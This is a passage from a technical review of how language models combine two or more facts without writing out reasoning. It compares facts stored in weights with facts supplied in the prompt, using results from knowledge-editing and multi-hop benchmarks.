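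The result for unexposed people doesn't have this problem. With all four formats, the model still answered 82% of single questions about them. When it answered both single questions correctly, it never answered the two-hop question correctly, a compositionality gap of 100%. So training on two-hop statements about 50,000 people did not teach it to combine facts about anyone else. Similarly, 450 demonstrations did not help the larger models in the experiment with Russ and Hay.

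Both the main model and the Llama-style one had about 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest version of GPT-2. The baseline without extra text also failed at 354 million and 774 million parameters. Llama 3 8B is about ten times larger than the largest of these and was trained on far more varied text. Karmim and colleagues argue that size would not change their conclusion, because other researchers have found a compositionality gap in models of up to 175 billion parameters. But a gap can persist even when a model composes many facts successfully, as Llama did with about 31% of the questions it could answer in the experiment with Nadia. Results from models of GPT-2's size are therefore a poor guide to how often a large model fails.

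### Practice with the bridge entity

Pretraining may give a model practice in using Scala and Finland as bridge entities, but no text had ever used Hay this way. This difference could explain these results. Web text contains many sentences that use a familiar entity without naming it. For example, an article might say that a director returned to her home country and mention its capital in the next line. A model can predict the capital better if it goes from the director to Finland and from Finland to Helsinki.

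This idea is close to Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis about why their experiment failed. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains a model to produce "Hay" as an output, while learning where Hay was born trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Latent composition requires the model to use its own internal output as an input, and training on single facts does nothing to make the output form of "Hay" match the input form. The forms may match better for a familiar entity, which has appeared in both roles many times, but Balesni and colleagues present this only as speculation.

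An experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of practice. They assigned a random animal to each of 20 real cities, such as a tiger to Tokyo. They also invented 80 people and two relations, "dax", which links a person to a city, and "wug", which links the person to that city's animal. If Grace Miller "dax" Tokyo, then she "wug" the tiger. They trained OLMo on both kinds of statement, but none of the statements paired a city directly with its animal. They then taught the model the cities of 20 new people and tested whether it could work out their animals.

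It could, if it was trained in the right order. The model did well if it had learned the first 80 people's cities before their animals, or had learned both together. It did much worse if it had learned all the animals first, even though it learned the same statements in the end. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that when the model is trained on the statement that Grace Miller "wug" the tiger, it can make the tiger easier to predict by linking Tokyo to it, but only if it has already learned that Tokyo is her city. Otherwise, it can only memorize the pairing of Grace Miller with the tiger. The effect was weaker in the other three models, and in some settings the order made little difference.

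They also checked whether the model had learned something it could reuse. They took the change in OLMo's weights from training on the animal statements and added it to another copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same 80 people. The second copy could work out most of the animals that followed from its own cities. The mean rank of the correct animal fell from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 in a control whose added weights came from training on the animal statements alone. The change also carried over some of the original pairings of people and animals, so the model had memorized part of what it read.

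Neither the new people's cities nor the cities' animals came from pretraining, so the model composed two synthetic facts latently. Latent composition therefore doesn't always require a natural fact. However, the cities were familiar, and training had included the step from each city to its animal for about four other people.

This may be why composition worked for the new people here but failed for the unexposed people in the experiment by Karmim and colleagues. The new people shared their cities with people from the earlier training, whereas the unexposed people had friends and enemies only among themselves, so their bridge entities had never appeared in a composed statement either. The failure could have come from the model's lack of practice with the friend rather than from anything about the person named in the question.

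The number of people who share a bridge entity could also matter. In the animal experiment, learning one link from a city to an animal covered about four people. In the biographies, each person was on average the friend of one other person and the enemy of one other. Learning to reuse Delia Crane's birth city would therefore replace only about two memorized answers, which is a much smaller benefit.

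The model that learned the new mayors' names, however, could use those facts as a second hop even though it had never seen them in a composed statement. So practice with the particular fact isn't required, although practice with Tokyo as a bridge entity may still have helped.

Models can also fail to combine two new facts when the bridge entity is familiar. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught six models pairs of new facts about real entities from biomedical and academic databases. One pair linked the embryo to a protein, IGFBP3, and that protein to a drug, mecasermin. The models recalled between 97% and 99.8% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-hop questions in the main tests. In a separate comparison of two fine-tuning methods, they answered about 30%.

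Failures of latent composition explain only part of these low scores. Even with a chain of thought, the largest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, answered only 39% of the biomedical two-hop questions correctly, up from 12% without one. Questions such as which protein the embryo expresses also have many correct answers, which makes the test noisier. And IGFBP3 is a much less common name than Tokyo, so the models may have had little practice with it. The result is evidence against the idea that models can do latent composition with any real entity, but it is consistent with the idea that practice matters.

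Dai and colleagues also found that teaching a model more facts at once tended to widen the gap between recall and use. This makes it harder to dismiss the difference between 1,386 facts and about 20 in the experiments by Balesni and colleagues. Part of the apparent advantage of natural facts could come from teaching the model less new material.

Even well-known natural facts differ in how useful they are to a model. In the experiment with Nadia, Llama failed to use about two thirds of the natural facts it could recall. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) separates "active" facts, which help a model generalize, from "inert" facts, which it can only recall. Whether a linear calculation on the model's internal numbers could read out a fact before fine-tuning was the best predictor of whether the fact would help, and it worked better than testing recall.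 The paper tested inferences that follow a statistical rule, not two-hop questions, so the predictor might not work for composition.

Practice with the bridge entity probably explains some of the advantage of natural facts, but none of these experiments separates it from familiarity, the number of new facts or the way the model stored them. Researchers could test this more cleanly by changing the biographies to give some unexposed people a friend from the exposed half. The person in the question would then be new, but the bridge entity would have appeared in composed statements. If the model can say where the friend was born, practice with the friend was what mattered. If it still fails, the person named in the question may need to appear in composed statements too. Varying how many people share each friend, while holding the total number of facts constant, would show how much practice a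 model needs.

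## Testing familiar facts from memory and from the prompt

A model with one fact in its prompt and the other in its weights will probably do worse than with both facts in the prompt, and better than with both in its weights. In the most direct comparison so far, three large open models answered every two-hop question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% when they had to recall them. Natural facts suit this comparison best, because models often fail to compose synthetic ones.

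### Early results

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2023. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, Press's team asked the GPT-3 family of models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the models consistently failed to combine facts that they could recall separately. Many of the questions, such as one about the capital of the country a singer comes from, depended on a celebrity's birthplace. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reused 6,547 of these questions, in which the bridge entity was always one of 117 countries.

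Countries were much easier bridge entities than years in later tests by Yang and colleagues, so the GPT-3 models may have failed on relatively easy questions. Some of the models' correct answers may have come from shortcuts, which Press and colleagues did not fully control for.

Results for newer models also depended heavily on the type of question. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested nine models from the Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT families on questions about real facts, counting only questions for which the model knew both single facts. Without a chain of thought, the models scored 0% in more than half of the question categories, but they got some questions right in most categories when they used one. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the successes without a chain of thought came from facts that appeared together in pretraining documents.

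Even very small models can do well on a favorable set of questions. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) wrote 20 chains about famous subjects, such as the one from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris. Three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters recalled almost every individual fact and answered 11 or 12 of the 20 two-hop questions (55% or 60%). Far larger models reached 37% to 64% from memory on more carefully filtered chains. The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model can answer that question without recalling France, and other chains may have similar shortcuts.

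When these small models failed, they typically answered with the bridge entity. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country would find the right country but not go on to its capital, and would reply "Denmark".

### Comparing the two sources directly

Detkov and colleagues designed ImplicitHop, published in October 2026, to compare facts in the prompt with facts in the weights. They used 200 Wikidata chains of each length from one to six facts. The models had to immediately answer two-hop questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?"

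In the prompt condition, the researchers listed the chain's facts among those of the 16 decoy chains and gave every entity an invented name, so the model could not recall the facts from its weights. In the memory condition, they asked about the real entities without supplying any facts, and kept only chains in which the model knew every fact.

The table gives the results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, the three models that the paper reports in most detail.

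| Facts in the chain | All in the prompt | All in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 4 | 81% for Kimi | at most 12% |
| 6 | 4–29% | 2–6% |

With 17 chains in the prompt, a model that picked one of the final answers at random would be right about 6% of the time, so a score of 4% on six-fact chains is no better than guessing. Of the three models, only Kimi still did better than chance at that length.

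In both conditions, accuracy fell faster than it would if each extra fact carried the same risk of failure. A two-fact chain has one join and a four-fact chain has three. If a model made each join successfully 64% of the time, the best rate on two-fact chains, it would answer

**0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 26%**

of the four-fact questions. No model exceeded 12%. Kimi's scores with the facts in the prompt were 99% for three facts, 81% for four, 58% for five and 29% for six. The fourth fact cost it about 18% of its correct answers, the fifth 28% and the sixth half. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a model that needs some layers for each hop will eventually run out of them, wherever the facts come from. The limit just arrives much sooner when the model has to recall them.

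The drop in the memory condition is more striking because the longer chains that pass the single-fact check are probably about more famous entities, whose facts should be easier to recall than those in a typical two-fact chain.

### Real and invented names

ImplicitHop used invented names in the questions with facts in the prompt and real names in the questions from memory, so some of the difference in results could come from the names instead of the source of the facts.

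*MemoReason* gives some idea of how invented names affect performance. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, all nine models did significantly worse with invented versions of Wikipedia excerpts than with the originals. The largest drop for any model on any question type was 15.7 percentage points. When a model got an invented version wrong, it rarely gave the answer that was right for the original, so the drop did not come mainly from models repeating what they remembered.

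If invented names have a similar effect in ImplicitHop, they make the prompt condition harder. The real names in the memory condition may allow shortcuts that the filters missed, which would make that condition easier. Both effects would shrink the advantage of having the facts in the prompt, so naming is unlikely to explain it. The effect of invented names could be quite different in size in ImplicitHop, though, because the models in *MemoReason* read long passages and many of them are reasoning models.

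Detkov and colleagues also put the real facts in the prompt under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains, so the models could use the prompt, their memory or both. On six-fact chains the three models scored 36% to 71%, much better than with either source alone.

This improvement is too large to come from chains that a model could already answer from one source. A model that answered correctly only when the prompt alone or its memory alone was enough would score at most 29% + 6% = 35%, and only if the two sets of chains did not overlap. Even the weakest of the three models scored higher than that.

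One explanation is that the models took some facts from the prompt and others from memory within the same chain, as the mixed condition requires. But real names could also help a model rule out the decoys. A model that cannot complete a chain may still use the fact that the director of *Jaws* is a modern filmmaker to rule out any birth year in the 1800s. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because every fact was available from both the prompt and memory.

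### When facts in the prompt are still hard to combine

Models that score perfectly on two-fact chains may still fail to combine other pairs of facts in a prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 open models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points, each labeled with a random pair of letters and connected to about three others. They then asked questions such as which point is exactly two steps from a given start.

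DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbor correctly 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time. Roughly 8 of the points are two steps from a typical start, so a random guess would be right about 14% of the time, and the weakest result was no better than that. When the models had to list every point two steps away, none got more than 12% of the lists right. The other 12 models, which ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern.

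The Wikidata chains are easier in that every relation has a single value, so a film leads to one director and the director leads to one birth year. On the graph, each step has several possible continuations. One leads back to the start, and others may lead to points that don't count because they are also direct neighbors of the start, so the model has to rule out shorter paths as well as follow one. A question about a contract's one governing law is closer to the Wikidata chains, while a question about which suppliers share a subcontractor is closer to the graph. The upper end of the range for the mixed condition depends on which of these a question resembles.

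### Longer chains in closed models

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested closed models on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (radon). The newest models he tested, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in November 2025.

Most of Greenblatt's chains start with a question whose answer is a number, such as an atomic number or someone's age at death. The next step uses that number to find an element, a US state or the winner of an award. For example, one question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. He chose question types where always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

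The models had to reply with the answer alone. He gave each model the question by itself, and then the question followed by the numbers from 1 to 300, which are called filler tokens because they contain no information about the answer.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
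| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions, and guessing could produce the second score. Gemini's 34% on three hops is about what we would expect if it made each join 60% of the time, since 0.6 × 0.6 is 36%. By the same calculation, it should have answered about 22% of four-hop questions, but every model, including Gemini, was at or near chance on those.

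Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first, so a lack of knowledge does not explain its failures.

A count from 1 to 300 is the same whatever the model has worked out, so unlike a chain of thought, it cannot carry an intermediate result back to the first layer. It gives the model more positions at which to compute, but no additional layers. Repeating the question several times worked about as well as counting.

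Some of the gain may come from better recall instead of better composition, since extra tokens also helped models recall single facts in tests by Gekhman and colleagues. Greenblatt's results also depended on how easily models could recall the facts. When he limited the questions to better-known facts, Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, although Gemini fell from 60% to 53%.

Gemini's scores are somewhat uncertain because Google offers no setting that turns off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Greenblatt instead wrote the beginning of the model's reply, showed it 20 worked examples, and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. He sent the questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. If the model sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter did not return the reasoning, he would have credited Gemini with latent composition that it had not done. He estimated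 a little under a 10% chance that this seriously inflated the scores. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions supports his figures, because hidden reasoning would have made those questions easy. The unusual setup might also have lowered Gemini's scores.

### Recalling two facts at once

A two-hop question requires two recalls, and the second depends on the result of the first. Greenblatt tested whether this dependence matters by asking for sums, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. A model can recall these two numbers in either order or at the same time.

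Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of such sums right when he repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% with filler tokens. When he then asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. The facts differed between the two sets, because he left atomic numbers out of the sums in the harder one, but this is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Within one forward pass, these models apparently have much more trouble with a recall that depends on the result of an earlier step than with recalling two separate facts.

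This is encouraging for the mixed arrangement where the prompt gives the first hop, because the model has only one fact to recall and can start without recalling another first.

### Putting the same facts in the prompt

Greenblatt also put the facts for his questions into the prompt, giving Opus 4.5 a table of every possible value for each hop, such as the physics Nobel winner for each year. When he repeated the question and the tables in the prompt, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. From memory, it had done worse on two-hop questions than Opus 4, which answered 31% correctly.

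This comparison keeps the real names in both cases, so it avoids the main weakness of ImplicitHop. It does not show that the model used only the prompt, because the model could also recall almost all the facts in the tables. But as Greenblatt points out, a model could answer by matching text from one table to the next, without any stored knowledge of chemistry or history.

The two tests had similar four-hop results. With the facts in the prompt, Opus 4.5 scored above 75% and Kimi scored 81%. From memory, no model in Greenblatt's test did noticeably better than chance, and none of the three models in ImplicitHop scored above 12%.

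Balesni and colleagues ran the same comparison with their invented chains about people, spouses and birth cities. They put one chain in the prompt with ten others, in random order, and asked Llama 3 8B the two-hop question without fine-tuning it. The model answered some of the questions immediately. It had performed at chance after learning the same kind of facts from separate training documents.

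The two tests used the same names and subject matter, so neither can explain this difference. The researchers suggest that facts in the prompt are easier because attention can reach both directly, without recall from the feed-forward layers. Random guessing among the 11 cities would also produce some correct answers, so accuracy above zero does not by itself show composition. The result is most useful alongside results from larger models, where two-fact chains in the prompt no longer cause difficulty.

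### What has improved

Models have become better at combining memorized facts without a chain of thought. On Greenblatt's two-hop questions, the best score rose from 9.7% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 46% without filler tokens. In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle to combine facts this way, and chose the sum about uranium and Euler as a test for 2026. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 each got it right in all 128 attempts.

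A broader measure also shows steady growth in what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 sets of questions about mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. They estimated how long a person would need to answer each question, then found the time at which each model was right half the time. This time horizon was about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and has doubled about once a year since 2019, though the 95% interval for the doubling time is wide, from 167 to 691 days.

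Ward and colleagues note that the equivalent figure for software tasks with a chain of thought doubled about twice as fast. They attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to reasoning that models write out. Their questions cover much more than two-hop recall, so the trend cannot be used to predict when a model will combine stored facts as well as it combines facts in its prompt. Neither ImplicitHop nor Greenblatt's test includes a closed model released in 2026, so the best current score from memory could well be higher than 60%.

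Newer models have also become better at using facts from the prompt, so improvement in using memory has not simply closed the gap between the two sources. Two-fact chains are now too easy to measure further progress in using the prompt, and the remaining gap is clearer in chains of three or four facts.

Neither test measures the mixed condition, either, because no chain has one fact only in the prompt and another only in the weights. For two-fact chains like those in ImplicitHop, a reasonable guess is that models would score between the 37% to 64% they get from memory and the 100% they get from the prompt. Models recall single facts reliably, so they might score near the top of that range when a question needs only one recall. The score could also fall below the range if passing a result from one source to the other is harder than using the same source twice.

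## Testing one fact in the prompt with one in the weights

If a model fails to combine two stored facts, putting either one in the prompt should help. Experiments support this for the first-hop fact. In the strongest result, GPT-3 correctly answered 83% to 100% of two-hop questions when the prompt supplied that fact. The evidence is weaker for the second-hop fact because it contains the answer, which a model may copy from the prompt without recalling the first fact.

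### The same new fact in two positions

The clearest early test of both positions is in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023). Its benchmark, RippleEdits, covers knowledge editing, which is changing a fact in a trained model without retraining it. Changing one fact should also change the facts that depend on it.

For example, one edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. A "Compositionality I" question then asks for the profession of Prince's sibling. The new fact is the first hop, and the model must recall Carminowe's profession for the second. A "Compositionality II" question asks for the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records. The model must first recall that Prince founded the label, and the new fact is the second hop.

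Researchers had already studied related problems. In *Leap-of-Thought*, Talmor and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to combine statements in its input with knowledge from pretraining. According to Cohen and colleagues, Onoe and colleagues (2023) tested how well models reason about entities that did not appear in pretraining. RippleEdits is especially useful here because it tests the same new fact in both positions.

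Cohen and colleagues supplied the new fact either by editing it into the weights or by leaving the weights unchanged and writing it in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". Each edit used one of three methods. ROME makes a small, targeted change to the feed-forward layers, MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to produce the changes.

The edits came from three groups of Wikidata facts:

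- 2,000 "recent" facts, which somebody had added or changed in the 250 days after July 2022.
- 1,000 "random" facts, which the researchers made false by swapping in another object of the same type, such as London for the capital of France.
- 1,000 "popular" facts, made false in the same way, about subjects with some of the most viewed pages on Wikipedia.

The recent group is closest to the mixed condition, because the models had probably not learned those facts and the prompt did not contradict them. The models may still have learned some of them, since people can add a fact to Wikidata years after it became widely known.

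The researchers kept an edit only if the model could state the new fact afterwards. They also checked what the model knew beforehand. For example, before giving someone a new mother and asking about siblings, they checked that the model could name that woman's children. After these checks, GPT-3's results covered 822 of the 2,000 recent edits and, on average, 55% of their questions. The description of the check could also mean that the model had to answer each two-hop question correctly before the edit. If so, the test includes only chains the model could already combine, and the scores overstate how well it handles chains in general.

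The models could write up to 20 tokens, and an answer counted as correct if the expected name appeared anywhere in them. That is too short for much reasoning but long enough to mention the bridge entity first, so the test does not strictly require latent composition.

### When the prompt gives the first hop

The table shows accuracy on questions like the one about the profession of Prince's sibling. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, so the researchers could give it the new facts only in its prompt.

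| Model | Group of facts | First hop edited into the weights with ROME | First hop in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Recent | 47.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters | Recent | 54.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion parameters | Popular | 29.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Recent | – | 100% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Random | – | 83.3% |
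| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Popular | – | 86.1% |

GPT-3's scores of 83% or more are much better than the results of Press and colleagues, who found that models of the same family consistently failed to combine facts from memory. The questions were different, so we can't calculate how much having one fact in the prompt helped.

GPT-NeoX is the exception, because it did much better with popular facts in its prompt than in its weights, but much worse with recent ones. This could be partly because each method was tested on its own set of questions. An edit that succeeded in the prompt might have failed in the weights and been left out of that set.

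Another possible reason is that the models often declined to answer. Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers for each model and method, drawn from all their question types. With the fact in the prompt, 65% of GPT-NeoX's failures and 71% of LLaMA's were replies such as "unknown" or "a mystery", and only 10% or 11% repeated the model's original answer. After ROME, 40% of GPT-NeoX's failures and 45% of LLaMA's were such non-answers. The words "Imagine that" in the prompt may have made the models treat the fact as part of a story in which anything could be true.

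The test was also easier than most real uses of a prompt, because the prompt contained no decoy facts. A model could find Carminowe without using the words "sibling" or "Prince". It still had to recall his profession, so a correct answer required both the prompt and the weights unless the model guessed.

### When the prompt gives the second hop

GPT-3 correctly answered 91.3% of the questions about recent facts, 89.7% about random facts and 65.6% about popular ones when its prompt included the second hop. These scores are hard to interpret because the correct answer is the only new name in the prompt, so a model could copy it without knowing who founded Paisley Park Records.

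GPT-3 still missed about a third of the questions about popular facts, even though it could have copied the answers. This may be because the prompt contradicted facts the model had learned well.

When the new fact is in the weights, the prompt contains only the question, so copying is not possible. Here the position made little difference for GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These are its average scores over the three groups of facts.

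| Editing method | New fact in the first hop | New fact in the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| MEMIT | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 17.0% | 13.6% |

When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned facts into OLMo, the model used them more reliably in the first hop than in the second. ROME scored evenly across the two hops, which suggests that the difference depends on how a fact gets into the weights, although the two studies also used different models and questions.

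GPT-3 has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, so comparing GPT-2's 38% with GPT-3's 66% to 91% would not isolate what the prompt contributes to the second hop. Across all six of the benchmark's question types, several of which need no composition, putting facts in the prompt outscored ROME by more than 10 points for GPT-NeoX and 29 points for LLaMA.

### A new comparison with later editing methods

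Editing methods have changed since 2023, but putting the new fact in the prompt still scored higher when Singh (2026) repeated the comparison in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*. The test used 100 edits from RippleEdits, with the same subjects for every method. On Qwen2.5-7B, putting the fact in the prompt scored 43.8%, while the three weight-editing methods scored between 14.2% and 16.8%.

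The three were ROME; AlphaEdit, which restricts each change so that it disturbs other knowledge less; and WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory. Singh also tested his own method, INLAY, which leaves the model unchanged and keeps new answers in an external table. When a question seems to match an entry, INLAY raises the probability of each token in the stored answer until the model outputs it.

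The total score combines "propagation", which measures whether the consequences of an edit follow, with "preservation", which measures whether other facts about the same subject stay unchanged.

| Method | Total, Qwen | Propagation, Qwen | Preservation, Qwen | Propagation, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact in the prompt | 43.8% | 45.3% | 40.8% | 45.7% |
| INLAY | 28.7% | 34.6% | 17.0% | 31.3% |
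| AlphaEdit | 16.8% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 17.0% |
| ROME | 14.5% | 16.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% |
| WISE | 14.2% | 5.1% | 32.5% | 47.7% |
| No edit | 15.2% | 4.3% | 37.2% | 2.6% |

The totals fit a formula that counts propagation twice:

**(2 × 45.3% + 40.8%) / 3 ≈ 43.8%**

Because of the preservation part, a model that never receives the new fact still scores 15.2%. On Qwen, ROME and WISE scored slightly below this baseline, and AlphaEdit scored less than 2 points above it. The gap between 43.8% and roughly 15% is therefore a poor measure of how well the methods support composition.

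Two-hop questions would count toward propagation. On propagation, the prompt beat all three weight editors on Qwen, scoring 45.3% against their 5.1% to 20.6%. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Cohen and colleagues had also tested, WISE scored 2 points higher than the prompt, but with 100 edits, that difference could easily be chance. Singh also let WISE's edits accumulate, as it is designed to be used, but tested the other methods one edit at a time, so the comparison with WISE is less even than the rest.

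Propagation is still too broad to measure composition. Singh does not report Compositionality I and II separately, and RippleEdits also has questions that use another name for the same subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson. These questions need no second fact about the world, and in the original study every model and method scored at least 86.8% on them.

INLAY can only recite a stored answer. As Singh points out, it cannot combine that answer with anything else, so it could output "Nicholas Carminowe" but not his profession. It still raised propagation from 4.3% to 34.6% on Qwen. Almost all of that gain must come from questions whose answer is the new fact's own object, which include every question with the new fact in the second hop. A model could answer the same questions by copying from its prompt, so copying may account for a large part of the 45.3% scored with the new fact in the prompt.

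### Finding the second hop in a long document

A long document makes copying harder because it contains many names besides the answer. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) hid single sentences from the NoLiMa benchmark in 10,000 to 1 million characters of text from books. In one example, the hidden sentence is that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question is which character cannot eat brandade.

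The answer depends on three facts. The model must recall that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish, and it must find in the text that Stuart is vegan. We can treat the sentence about Stuart as the second hop, because it leads from the diet to the answer.

Each question had an easier version that named the ingredient, asking, for example, which character cannot eat fish-based meals. The model still has to recall what vegans avoid, but not what brandade is. The difference in performance between the two versions therefore measures how much the extra recall lowers performance.

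The table averages the paper's results over six document lengths, from 10,000 to 100,000 characters. The models had to reply with only the answer.

| Model | Question names the ingredient | Question names only the dish or drink |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 72% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98% | 61% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 36% |
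| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 61% | 24% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have no hidden reasoning mode, so their scores are the best evidence of latent composition. GPT-4.1 made no mistakes, and GPT-4o scored about 10 points lower on the version that required the extra recall. GPT-5 also scored 100% on both versions, but it normally reasons before replying.

Most of these models did much worse when the question left out the ingredient, so they apparently needed it to find the right sentence. If Stuart is the only person in the text with a dietary restriction, a model could instead choose him for any question about food, but it would then do about equally well on both versions.

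The test's main weakness is that it covers very few facts. Besides the brandade chain, it has only one other, in which a character is lactose intolerant and the question is about a cappuccino. Banerjee and colleagues tested each chain with two wordings of the written fact and four places in the text, for a total of 16 trials at each length. GPT-4.1's perfect score is therefore strong evidence about brandade and cappuccino, but it doesn't show how often the model would succeed with other stored facts.

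For some models, the extra recall lowered accuracy more in longer documents. At 1 million characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered every question that named the ingredient, but only 37.5% of those that named the dish or drink. GPT-4.1 fell from 87.5% to 75%, a difference of two answers.

The second-hop position creates another problem when a search tool chooses what goes in the prompt. A search based on the word "brandade" is unlikely to return a sentence about a vegan. Banerjee and colleagues split documents into pieces and ranked them by similarity to the question. In documents of 1 million characters, they had to keep the top 96 pieces to be sure of finding the evidence for questions that named the ingredient. For the other questions, which involved finding both facts, they had to keep 890 of about 5,730. A stronger ranking model cut this to 149 in one of the books, still far more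 than a typical search tool would pass on.

### Writing the other fact as well

Banerjee and colleagues also added the stored fact to the prompt, in a sentence describing brandade as a fish-based dish made with salted cod. The prompt then contained every fact about the dish and the person. If recalling what brandade is had been the main difficulty, this should have helped a lot.

With both sentences in the text, models answered 76% of the questions on average. With only one sentence, and the same instruction to cite the supporting lines, the eight closed models averaged about 74%, and all eleven models, including the three open ones, averaged roughly 60%. The 76% might cover either group, so writing the second fact in the text gained about 2 points if it covers only the closed models, or about 16 if it covers all eleven.

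Individual models varied considerably around the average. GLM-5.2 scored 79% with both facts, averaged over all document lengths, and 54% with one fact, averaged over the six shorter documents. If longer documents are harder, adding the second sentence raised its score by at least 25 points. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 9% with one fact in the shorter documents to 28% with both. Nemotron did not improve, scoring about 15% with one fact and 12% with both.

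Having to cite lines seems to have been a large part of GPT-OSS's difficulty. When it could reply with the answer alone, it scored 36% with only one fact in the text, which is higher than its score with both facts in the text and citations required.

The gains are approximate because the setups differed. With one written fact, the sentence about Stuart appeared at the start, at the end or at one of two points in between, but with two it was always exactly in the middle. Models often use information in the middle less well, so the comparison may understate the gain.

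The added sentence may also have introduced a clue or a distraction, because it presents the description of brandade as something a character said. This put a name next to "Brandade", which was the correct name if the speaker was Stuart and a wrong one otherwise. A plain statement that brandade contains fish would have avoided both problems.

### Letting the model write the stored fact

The model can also write the missing fact itself. Banerjee and colleagues asked models for up to three sentences of reasoning before the answer and citations. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 points on questions that named the ingredient and 12.3 points on questions that named only the dish or drink, where GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS each gained 23.6 points.

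Having the second fact in the text gave the same two models similar gains, roughly 25 points for GLM-5.2 and 19 for GPT-OSS. So the models probably knew what was in brandade and cappuccino but often failed to use that knowledge when they had to answer immediately.

Singh found a similar benefit on MQuAKE-CF, a set of multi-hop questions about edited facts. In 277 of its 354 groups of questions, exactly one fact in a chain of two or three is new, so the model has to take the rest from its weights. The system was right 22.5% of the time when it answered each question in a single step.

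Singh then had the system answer one hop at a time, and accuracy fell to 5%. The program looked for every hop in its store of edited facts and stopped when it found nothing there. Once it could use the model's own knowledge for those hops, accuracy rose to 47.5%, more than double what it was before the hops were separated.

### Which fact helps more

In principle, supplying the first hop in the prompt should work better than supplying the second, because the model can start retrieving facts about the bridge entity as soon as its name appears.

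GPT-3's results on RippleEdits fit this only in part. Across the three groups of facts, it averaged 90% with the first hop in the prompt and 82% with the second hop there. Accuracy was higher with the first hop in the prompt for recent facts (100% against 91.3%) and popular facts (86.1% against 65.6%), but lower for random ones (83.3% against 89.7%). Since the second-hop questions allowed copying, the true advantage of supplying the first hop could be larger than 8 points.

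However, these questions differ in their bridge entity as well as in the position of the new fact. The bridge entity is Carminowe when the new fact about Prince's sibling is the first hop, and Prince, who is far more famous, when it is the second. The models' weights may therefore store much more information about Prince than about Carminowe.

The benchmark's Wikipedia traffic figures give a rough idea of this effect. In the recent group, the facts' objects averaged about 2,850 page views a day and their subjects about 190, so familiarity should favor supplying the first hop. In the popular group, the subjects averaged about 7,380 and the objects 1,180, which should favor supplying the second. GPT-3 did better in both groups when the first hop was supplied, so familiarity alone does not explain its results.

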